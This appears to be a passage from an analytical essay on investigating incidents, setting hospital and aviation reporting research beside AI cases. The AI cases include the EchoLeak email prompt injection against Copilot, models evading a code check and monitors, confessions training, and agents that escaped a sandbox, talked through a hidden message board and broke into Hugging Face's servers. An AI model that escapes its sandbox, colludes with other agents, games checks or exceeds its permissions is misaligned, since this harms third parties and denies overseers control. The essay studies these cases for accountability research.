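Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data, without the user doing anything. Some causes were clear from public information. The scaffolding hadn't filtered out the malicious input, and anyone could email the inbox. But without the logs and the chain of thought, outsiders couldn't tell whether Copilot's model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's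 own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway, so they couldn't judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate.

Such records often don't last long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If the clinic took six weeks to notice a problem, the most useful evidence might already be gone.

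### Testing why the model did it

Even with complete logs, investigators may know exactly what a model did but not why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. But a model that was deliberately evading oversight would get round the filter. The essay calls the action a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knew it was going against the user's intentions and went ahead.

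The clinic's best fix is to have the calendar ask for approval when an agent cancels more than five appointments at once. A merely persistent agent will stop at that limit, but one that is trying to avoid it can cancel 60 appointments in twelve batches of five. The 5% miss rate in the fault tree would then be meaningless.

Investigators usually look for possible explanations in the chain of thought, then test them by resampling, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point in a recorded incident, often with edited evidence, to see whether it acts differently. The clinic's developer could run the model 100 times from the moment the calendar tool failed, and then another 100 times after adding the instruction "if the tool fails, stop and tell reception". If the workarounds disappeared, the missing instruction would be a contributing cause that is very easy to fix. In a similar case,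 Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool and broke that instruction when the tool was corrupted. According to the essay, this looked like possible deception, but it stopped when researchers told the model what to do if the tool didn't work.

An incident usually has more than one cause. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked the AI model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. One of the company's files revealed that its main client was using its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs, but never did so when the researchers replaced that file with something harmless. Removing only the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several concerns together.

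They also found that some causes had a visible effect only after others were removed. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once they had removed several other concerns. Similarly, in the example of the three people who poison the lake, removing any one dose leaves the outcome unchanged. If an investigator changes one factor alone and sees no difference, that factor may still have contributed to the incident.

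The model's explanations were a poor guide to which concern mattered most, because the ethical reason had the largest effect but was not the one that appeared most often among the many given. The rate was also 88% when the email went to the company's board but 23% when it went to a regulator, which is hard to explain if the main aim was to expose wrongdoing.

Establishing that a model knew it was doing wrong is harder still. *Model Incrimination*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studied an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. In one task, the model had to add an automatic code check to a software library, but the check then blocked its work because the library was already full of errors. In 13% of runs, the model found a way round the check instead of fixing all the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, so the researchers concluded that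 it was avoiding effort. They then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that knew it had cheated might be expected to choose the narrower review more often after cheating, but this one didn't. It may have suspected a test or not understood the choice, so the result is only weak evidence that it didn't know it had cheated.

### The limits of resampling, ablation and interpretability

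Resampling works only if investigators can recreate the incident. They need at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time, which may not be enough if the agent was using live websites. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having another language model imitate the websites' replies, but the imitation may differ from the real replies in a way that mattered to the incident. Models also respond somewhat randomly, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Repeated reruns can show how often a model does something in that situation, but not exactly what happened the first time.

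Editing a model's reasoning can also push it towards an answer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted agents reasoning about their next move on a grid and added a sentence in which the agent seemed to double-check and decide that its second choice was correct. Even when a model had been at least 95% likely to make a different move, it switched 62.5% of the time. When it had been less than 70% likely to do so, it switched every time. So if investigators write "this is a real hospital" into a model's reasoning and the model stops, the fact may have mattered, or the model may have followed the newest sentence. It is safer to change the evidence in the environment and test a neutral edit of the same length for comparison.

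Resampling shows what a model responds to, but not where it got the tendency. To look for the source, developers can use training-data ablation, which means removing part of the training data, training the model again, and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. If leaving out a set of tasks that rewarded persistence stopped the clinic's agent from working around broken tools, those tasks would be a likely source. Repeating the whole training of a large model for one incident is too expensive to be practical. Developers can repeat only the last stage or use a smaller model, but the result may not hold for the original model. Removing one set of tasks will also change little if several sets taught the same habit.

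Investigators can use interpretability methods to examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it produces while working. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after extra training on one narrow subject, and the differences revealed what the subject was. That could help an investigator who suspects that a recent update caused an incident. However, mixing ordinary text into the extra training largely removed the traces, so the method may work less well on developers' main models, which are trained on very varied material. Researchers have tested most interpretability methods on single answers or short pieces of reasoning, while an agent's transcript may contain thousands of steps.

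None of these methods lets investigators check their explanation against a known correct one. *Model Incrimination* therefore relies on different experiments supporting the same explanation, which is reasonable as long as the experiments don't all share a flaw.

### What METR wants investigators to ask

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, METR proposed a general plan for investigating such incidents. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions that it wants investigators to answer. Some are about what happened:

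- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with what safeguards?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did it try to deceive people, or work with other copies of the model?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

The rest are about causes and fixes:

- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour?
- Did it appear suddenly?
- Would the developer's planned changes reliably deal with the underlying causes?

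METR would like independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them in depth. These researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or use the original test environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also run ablations. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

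The question about planned changes is the most useful addition, because a company can describe an incident accurately and still choose a fix that doesn't match it. It is also the hardest question to answer from outside the company. An investigator with only the transcripts could tell the clinic that its agent works around broken tools, but would have to take the developer's word that retraining had cut the rate of such workarounds from 30% to 10%.

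### An immature practice

Few AI incidents get anything like this treatment. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (July 2026) called incident analysis "nascent" and found no standard way to classify incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, offers several classifications but has applied none of them to all its entries. Official report forms also differ. The European Commission's draft form has an open text box for the likely cause and leaves definitive root causes for a final report. The OECD's framework records whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor and includes categories such as human error.

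Categories can also hide the detail that a fix depends on. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database could record both as collisions with the same technical cause, even though an engineer would have to fix different things. One researcher has used language models to build fault trees from published incident reports, which produces a list of possible causes with little effort. But if a report doesn't mention that reviewers always approve the template, the tree won't include it.

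Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely used system for collecting near misses, which older high-risk industries record routinely. In the clinic's fault tree, the checks catch half of the agent's workarounds, so there is about one near miss for every harmful day. A single clinic would need decades to learn much from its near misses, but a thousand clinics with the same agent would have about 1,100 a year. If someone collected them, there would be enough to replace the fault tree's invented percentages with measured ones.

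## Does less blame produce more reports and stronger fixes?

People who want to keep blame out of inquiries usually promise a practical benefit, which depends on three claims:

1. People who are less afraid of punishment report more of what goes wrong.
2. Organisations that receive more reports understand their problems better and choose better fixes.
3. Those fixes lead to less harm.

The first claim could be true even if the others are false. At the clinic, the on-call worker might freely admit to dismissing the alert, the manager might respond with another email about reading alerts carefully, and the agent might cancel another 60 appointments in the spring. There is fairly good evidence that less fear leads to more reports, but much weaker evidence for the other claims.

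### Danish air traffic control

The best-known evidence comes from Denmark. Around 2000, Danish air traffic controllers often didn't report losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, because they feared sanctions. A law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, controllers who report an event within 72 hours can't be prosecuted or disciplined for it, unless it was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Their employer can still retrain them or take them off duty if they are no longer competent.

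GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, reports that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. These often-quoted figures exaggerate the effect. Reports of losses of separation, the one type of event we can compare, roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. All the earlier reports seem to have been about losses of separation, and most of the new ones about lesser events that controllers hadn't reported before. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003), a conference paper that Denmark presented.

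A tripling is still a large effect, but it is hard to say how much of it came from removing blame. Denmark's law lifted the threat of punishment for reported mistakes, but it also made it an offence not to report. Pilots had to report too, so a controller who kept quiet about a near miss risked the pilot reporting it. If the controller also reported it, the pilot's report couldn't incriminate the controller.

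Confidentiality may have mattered as much as immunity. In the presentation *Learning from Incidents*, Christensen (2007), an official of the Danish aviation regulator, says that freedom-of-information rules forced the regulator to reveal the contents of reports in 1997. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, although the presentation mentions no new penalties.

Something similar happened in the Netherlands after a Boeing 767 had to abandon its take-off at Schiphol in 1998 because a 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports, Moxon reported for FlightGlobal. The head of the Dutch air traffic service said, "We are still suffering because of it."

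None of these comparisons has a control group, and the Dutch figure comes from officials who were arguing for open reporting. But people filed fewer reports when they lost protection in two countries, and more when Denmark restored it. American controllers also filed far more reports after they got their own voluntary safety programme. According to *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012), the officials who processed those reports said the controllers had also become more candid.

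### Why more reports don't mean less harm

The number of reports depends on how many things go wrong and how likely people are to report them. Suppose the clinic has 200 near misses a year and staff report 10% of them, or 20. The clinic then promises not to punish honest mistakes, and staff start reporting 60%. That gives 90 reports if near misses fall to 150, and 150 reports if they rise to 250. Reports go up a lot whether the clinic has become safer or more dangerous.

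The Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership to have fewer drug errors (*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, 1996). For six months, investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading charts, visiting every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. 159 staff also filled in a survey about their unit. Investigators had instead found more errors in the units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

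Some details suggest that good managers made nurses more open about mistakes, which is more plausible than making them careless. For errors that investigators knew about from voluntary reports, Edmondson found a correlation with coaching of 0.79. For errors that also showed up in the charts, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Another researcher, who hadn't seen the error counts or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking was close to the ranking by error rate, with one unit clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that the manager made her feel "on trial".

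With only eight units, a single unusual one could change the correlations considerably. Answers to the survey's direct question about whether mistakes were held against people were only weakly related to error rates, and that relationship could have been due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. Her study is good evidence that error counts are a poor way to compare units, but it doesn't show whether the open units were safer.

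### Newer studies of psychological safety

Edmondson's later work helped to popularise the term "psychological safety" for a workplace where people believe they can speak candidly. Three decades of research have not settled whether it protects patients. In *Psychological safety and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) looked for studies that compared it with a more objective measure than staff's own opinion of their hospital's safety. They found nine studies, eight of them American, with 17,926 participants, 88% of whom were nurses. Five studies found a significant relationship, but the outcomes differed so much that Montgomery and colleagues couldn't combine them and drew no clear conclusion.

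One difficulty is that researchers can interpret almost any result as good news. In a study of 47 workgroups at an American hospital, the groups with more psychological safety reported fewer errors, the opposite of what Edmondson found. Perhaps those groups had learned from their mistakes, but if they had reported more errors, someone could have called them more honest. In a radiation oncology department, doctors felt safer than their colleagues did but were less likely to use the reporting system, so people who feel able to speak up don't necessarily file reports.

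Outcomes that don't depend on staff reports are more informative. Catheter infections are a reasonable example because hospitals can detect them with tests. A study of 432 nurses found no significant relationship between a unit's psychological safety and its rates of bloodstream or urinary infections from catheters. The claim needs to pass this sort of test, but the result doesn't rule out a benefit, since infections are only one kind of harm and depend on many other things.

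The evidence from whole hospitals isn't much more encouraging. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, surveyed 270 American hospitals, of which 211 had adopted a just culture, according to Physician's Weekly. Adoption wasn't associated with better public quality ratings or with staff saying that their hospital responded to errors less punitively. The second finding makes the first hard to interpret. If staff at these hospitals were as afraid of blame as staff elsewhere, we can learn from the study that announcing a just culture doesn't do much, but not what would happen if a hospital really had one.

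### Too many reports to analyse

More reports help only if someone has time to investigate them. The Danish air traffic service set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, who examined every loss of separation thoroughly and had ten weeks to finish each report. Most hospitals can't investigate on that scale. In one year, 20 committees at a French university hospital reviewed 1,707 adverse events and analysed 91 of them, about one in 19 (François, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2018, *Experience feedback committees*). The committees decided on 206 corrective actions.

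Choosing one event in 19 may be sensible, since many reports describe the same problem. But if the 20 committees can analyse only 91 events a year in total, doubling the number of reports gives them more events to choose from without increasing the number they can analyse. The study counted the committees' actions but didn't follow up whether patients were safer, so it can't show whether the committees chose well.

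How colleagues respond to a report also seems to matter. In *Speaking Up and Taking Action*, Bahadurzada, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2024) used repeated surveys of 14,943 patient-facing health workers. Psychological safety was associated with improvements in safety, and the association was stronger where people tended to treat problems as something to solve together. The main weakness is that these are survey answers, and people who like their workplace may rate everything about it highly.

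### Weak fixes from analyses without names

Three studies of hospital root-cause analyses suggest that analyses that avoid blame often fail to produce strong fixes, so blame may not be the main obstacle. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) covers 302 analyses from one American hospital. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) covers 36 public health services in the Australian state of Victoria, and *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) covers 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong. The Australian and Hong Kong studies graded each recommendation on the Veterans Affairs hierarchy.

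| Study | Period | Analyses | Recommendations | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg and colleagues | 2001–2008 | 302, of which 106 proposed fixes | 499 or 731 | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Hibbert and colleagues | 2010–2015 | 227 | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 2016–2018 | 214 | 760 | 2% | 15% | 82% |

(The abstract of the American study counts 731 fixes and the main text 499, so its percentages are best treated as approximate.)

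The most common fix at the American hospital was training, at 20%, followed by process changes and reminders about existing policy. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, the review team wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence", and recommended emphasising the policy at staff meetings. Cases of objects left inside patients recurred throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed each one. Kellogg and colleagues think this happened because the fixes were weak, which seems likely, but they studied only one hospital and did not compare these fixes with stronger ones.

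That hospital's reviewers could also conclude that an individual practitioner had failed to meet the standard of care, so its analyses weren't free of blame. Hong Kong is a better test because its reports withheld staff names, partly to reduce blame. Even so, 61% of recommendations there were for training and education, including counselling. The reports attributed 46% of root causes to staff behaviour, and the largest single group was "violations" of a policy or guideline. When Kwok and colleagues read the details, they found that in many of these violations somebody had forgotten a step or hadn't been aware of the situation. Withholding names had protected individuals from embarrassment, but the analyses still concluded that somebody should have been more careful.

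The percentages for Victoria and Hong Kong are only roughly comparable, because different reviewers graded the actions and the Hong Kong reviewers adapted the scale. The grades also reflect only the type of action each hospital proposed, not whether it worked.

Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, offer several explanations for weak fixes that have little to do with blame. Aviation uses professional accident investigators, while hospitals usually rely on their own staff, who may have little training in investigation. These staff have 45 days in the United States or 60 in the United Kingdom, and finishing the report can become the aim. They also have to keep working with the people they investigate, so they may stop at a cause that everyone finds convenient. Some causes lie with suppliers of drugs or equipment, which the hospital can't order to make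 changes.

Hospitals also have to implement the fixes that reports recommend. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement between 45% and 70% of recommended actions. Victoria's 227 analyses produced about 90 strong recommendations. If its hospitals implemented them at that rate, between 40 and 64 would have taken effect, or roughly one for every four to six investigations. The true figure may well be lower, because strong fixes, such as redesigning an operating theatre, tend to be more expensive than weak ones, such as sending an email.

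Blame could still have contributed indirectly. Peerally and colleagues point out that staff hear about a "no-blame" culture while they see disciplinary hearings and lawsuits around them. An investigator who wants to spare a colleague may recommend training because it sounds harmless, and a director may prefer training to a finding that the director's own staffing levels caused the accident. Both are trying to avoid blame, but promising immunity to front-line staff would help only in the first case.

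### Whether harm falls

Very few studies have checked whether incident analyses make patients safer. Martin-Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety*, reviewed 21 studies and found only two that could show, to some extent, that the analyses had done so. Almost half the studies named the recommendations as the method's main weakness. The evidence on patient safety is mostly missing rather than negative, because serious accidents are so rare in any one hospital that a fix could prevent half of them without anyone being able to tell.

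Peerally and colleagues describe a fix that clearly failed. A surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a cataract operation because there were two in the room and the double check didn't catch the mistake. The hospital responded with a protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. The protocol established whom to blame for another mistake but did little to make one less likely. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens for a different patient.

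Denmark has a more hopeful example. Reports showed that private pilots kept entering runways without permission, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator ran a campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen gives 23 of these incidents in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The jump in 2003 could easily have come from pilots hearing about the campaign and reporting more. The later fall is harder to explain by changes in reporting, unless pilots lost interest in it again. It may also reflect fewer training flights, or an unusually bad year followed by ordinary ones. Still, the regulator learned from the reports where the problem was, chose a response and kept counting, which is more than most hospitals in these studies did. Christensen was less sure about the system as a whole, and included the question "Are the same old solutions being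 reiterated?" in a list of its possible weaknesses.

The evidence from software is thinner. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim found from more than 23,000 survey responses that teams delivered software faster and more reliably where people shared bad news and treated failures as a reason to investigate. But the same people described both their team's culture and its performance. To test whether blameless postmortems lead to better fixes, a company would have to assign similar outages to different kinds of review and count how often they recurred. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

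### What liability adds

Fear discourages people from reporting, but it can lead an organisation to pay for a fix. In the early 1980s, American anaesthetists had some of the highest malpractice insurance premiums in medicine. Their professional society studied closed legal claims, found that many patients had been injured when nobody noticed they weren't getting enough oxygen, and promoted monitors that sound an alarm. Injuries and premiums both fell. People who favour liability can fairly argue that the cost of being sued gave anaesthetists a reason to look for a strong corrective action, although the technology was improving anyway.

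The same effect is hard to find across medicine. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether care is better where doctors face a greater risk of being sued.

| Outcome | Studies | No association | Limited or partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
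| Other measures of safety and quality | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Most of these studies compared places or periods with somewhat different levels of liability, using measures such as insurance premiums or legal limits on damages. They therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if patients couldn't sue at all. Insurance also weakens the threat of a lawsuit, because a careless doctor seldom pays the damages personally. The review gives good reason to doubt that raising the risk of lawsuits would make care safer. It doesn't give a reason to abolish them, especially since compensating injured patients is worth doing whether or not it deters anyone.

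Some hospitals have tried to get the benefits of both approaches. In a communication-and-resolution programme, the hospital tells patients what went wrong, investigates, apologises, and offers compensation when its care was at fault. Staff can speak more freely because the hospital pays the compensation, not the individual. After the University of Michigan introduced such a programme, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75 (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010). A similar programme at the University of Illinois nearly doubled incident reports and halved claims, according to Lambert and colleagues (2016).

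Those results weaken the argument that admitting fault is too expensive. But claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, and people who ran the programme helped write the study. Neither study shows that fewer patients were injured. Still, at the clinic, a programme like this would give the 60 patients an explanation and repair without making the on-call worker a defendant. A blameless review or an ordinary lawsuit probably wouldn't do both.

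### Answering for the process or the result

Besides changing who bears the cost, as the Michigan programme does, organisations can change what people have to answer for. Under process accountability, people have to justify how they made a decision, while under outcome accountability they are judged only on how it turned out. Laboratory studies have often found that outcome accountability leads to worse judgement, which fits the view of just culture advocates, who object to punishing people for bad luck.

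In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. People held accountable in any of these ways did better than those who weren't. Those judged on accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but those judged on reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped other people forecast. People judged on both showed some of each benefit.

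This is stronger evidence than most of the hospital studies, because people were randomly assigned to groups. It supports a mixed approach, in which investigators ask people to explain their reasoning and the organisation also tracks whether its incidents recur. It probably doesn't support judging the clinic's manager on one bad day. The forecasters were scored on many questions, so luck tended to even out and they could learn from their mistakes. A manager may go years without a serious incident while skipping every review. Forecasters also had little to gain from hiding their errors, because the organisers could see them all.

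### Mersey Care

Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust that provides mental health care around Liverpool, has tried Dekker's restorative approach on a large scale. In 2016 it began asking who had been hurt and what they needed before considering discipline. *Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, 2019) found that suspensions and dismissals fell and that staff reported more adverse events. It estimated the economic benefit at about £2.5 million, or roughly 1% of the trust's total costs.

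Those savings could be real, and fewer suspensions are good for staff who did nothing wrong. But the study is weak evidence about safety. It compares the trust before and after the change, without a similar trust as a control, and Mersey Care was also taking over other services during that period. Suspending fewer staff was part of the policy, so the drop in suspensions shows that managers followed the policy, not that it worked. Reports went up, but they could have done so whether or not patients were safer. Dekker and senior managers from the trust co-wrote the study, and they had reasons to hope for a good result.

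A better test would introduce the programme in different parts of a trust at different times, in random order, and compare harms using data that doesn't depend on staff reports. It would also grade the fixes each part chose. A trust could run this test fairly cheaply, since it has to introduce the programme somewhere first.

### Confessions from models

Something like the Danish bargain might be possible with AI models. Developers who penalise misbehaviour only when they can see it may teach a model to hide it. OpenAI has tried rewarding a model for admitting to misbehaviour instead. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, and it works like this:

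1. The model does a task, and a grader scores the result as usual.
2. The model then receives a request for a confession, in which it has to list the instructions it was supposed to follow and say whether it followed them.
3. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty.
4. The confession's score doesn't raise or lower the reward for the task.

If the clinic's agent earned full marks by deleting appointments to avoid clashes, it would keep those marks whatever it confessed, and it could earn a further reward by admitting the deletions. Lying about them would gain it nothing on the task and could lower its score for the confession.

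OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, in situations designed to lead the model to break instructions, cheat or make things up. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well and had nothing to confess, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess was higher. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, that share would be 22%. Joglekar and colleagues describe the improvement from training as modest, because the model often confessed honestly before the training. They also found that many missed confessions came from confusion, as when the model failed to detect that it had broken an instruction, and rewarding honesty can do little to prevent such errors.

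Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) tried a related method in *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior*, training agents to call a reporting tool when they were behaving deceptively. In unfamiliar settings, these agents caused less undetected harm than agents overseen by monitoring models of similar ability. This is encouraging because a report made during the act could let someone intervene, while a confession comes after the appointments are gone. But in much of this work, researchers had instructed the agents to misbehave, and a model that developed its own harmful aim might use the reporting tool differently.

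The analogy with employees helps explain the design, but it fails in several ways. A Danish controller has to trust the law's promise, whereas a model doesn't need to trust anyone, because engineers can keep the two rewards separate in the training software. This makes the promise easier to keep, but developers could also easily break it by accident. If they later used confessions to decide which answers to penalise, training would start to reward the model for not confessing, even if nobody intended this.

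A more serious difference is that immunity doesn't reward a controller for letting two aircraft come too close, whereas confessions training leaves the model's full reward for cheating in place. The same training run can therefore make the model more honest about cheating and more likely to cheat. Developers still have to use the confessions to find the flawed grader and repair it. Otherwise the cause of the cheating will remain, much as the causes of errors remain when a hospital collects thousands of reports and responds only with a poster.

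The same model misbehaves and writes the confession, so a blind spot can affect both its behavior and its account of it. In Denmark, a pilot could report a near miss that the controller hadn't noticed or wanted to hide. A developer can get a similar check by keeping complete logs of the model's actions and having people compare a random sample of them with its confessions, including those in which it reported nothing wrong.

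## How did OpenAI and outside investigators explain the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own. OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on most of what happened but differ on what the agents were mainly trying to achieve. Neither account explains why people at OpenAI let the tests continue after the first warnings.

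### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular software weakness. An agent passes by retrieving hidden data called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer setup, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal service, and they found ways to leave each other messages there and to reach the internet through it.

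Once online, agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already public. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

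Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the incident had affected any OpenAI data.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report includes several earlier points at which staff might have stopped the agents:

- Around 26 May, a team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents going online without permission.
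- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the software service as a message board and as a way to move around the network. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had crashed the service, responders found that it had suffered an administrator-level break-in. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it.
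- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- On 19 July, another alert prompted an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face, a week after the break-in had ended.

The on-call staff were in much the same position as the clinic's on-call worker. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack things, so an alert about hacking may have looked like a normal part of the evaluation. Under Reason's substitution test, an investigator would consider whether other responders who saw the same evidence would also have let the run continue. Nobody outside OpenAI can apply that test, because the company doesn't reveal how many similar alerts the staff had dealt with, what instructions they had, or whether anyone senior agreed with them.

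The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board, but OpenAI had been training the research model while the board existed, and by 8 July its agents had made a new board. In the terms used here, OpenAI had fixed an operational failure but had not addressed the misalignment.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July response didn't know about the message board or grasp how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had traced an alert to it in June. This is an example of the problem of many hands, since information held within the company apparently didn't reach the people deciding whether to restart.

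### The causes OpenAI names

The most obvious cause was previously unknown flaws in the software service, without which the agents would probably have stayed in their sandboxes. After OpenAI closed several routes on 5 and 6 July, the agents found others within two days, so the lasting problem was that the test environment depended on one service having no undiscovered flaws.

Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The number of impossible tasks may be higher, because METR reports that ExploitGym's makers put the share at 30–40%. A model can sometimes get the right flag by cheating, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a task is possible in the intended way.

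OpenAI also blames the agents' persistence. It had trained the research model to keep going, and it gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy. Agents that reasoned longer were more likely to find the message board and join in.

Messages from other agents then changed what the agents did. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent noted that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of collaborating through improvised channels developed from training that rewarded them for working together through an approved tool.

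Finally, training had sometimes directly rewarded out-of-bounds behaviour. OpenAI had asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow it, so the agent took control of the underlying machine and changed the time there. It was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

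That makes training a plausible source of the behaviour, but the evidence is mostly a trend. OpenAI doesn't describe an ablation that would test whether the faulty tasks were responsible.

OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds two causes closer to management. OpenAI hadn't extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests, and it had responded poorly to early warnings. After the incident, OpenAI found that giving a model the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The post doesn't name the model. If the result holds for the research model, the instructions that OpenAI gave its agents may have been an important contributing cause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports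 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish those instructions.

### Was it a rare coincidence?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", by which it means impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But the combination isn't surprising, because all three conditions had been present for weeks. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate, and had chosen a test with 198 tasks that its models had never solved. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

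"Rare" may be accurate for a single agent, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, and METR counted about 1,200 on the message board. If one agent in 20 looks for a way out when it gets stuck, about a thousand of 20,000 stuck agents will do so. The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that more than 90% quickly joined it. Multiplying small probabilities, as the clinic did in its fault tree, would badly underestimate a risk like this.

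OpenAI has a better case for calling the break-in "unexpected", at least in scale. It says this was the first known time a group of agents attacked anyone without authorisation.

OpenAI's appeal to hindsight is also partly fair. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it changes "could" to "should", which is more candid because OpenAI is admitting that it fell short. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is blunter, describing warnings that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on".

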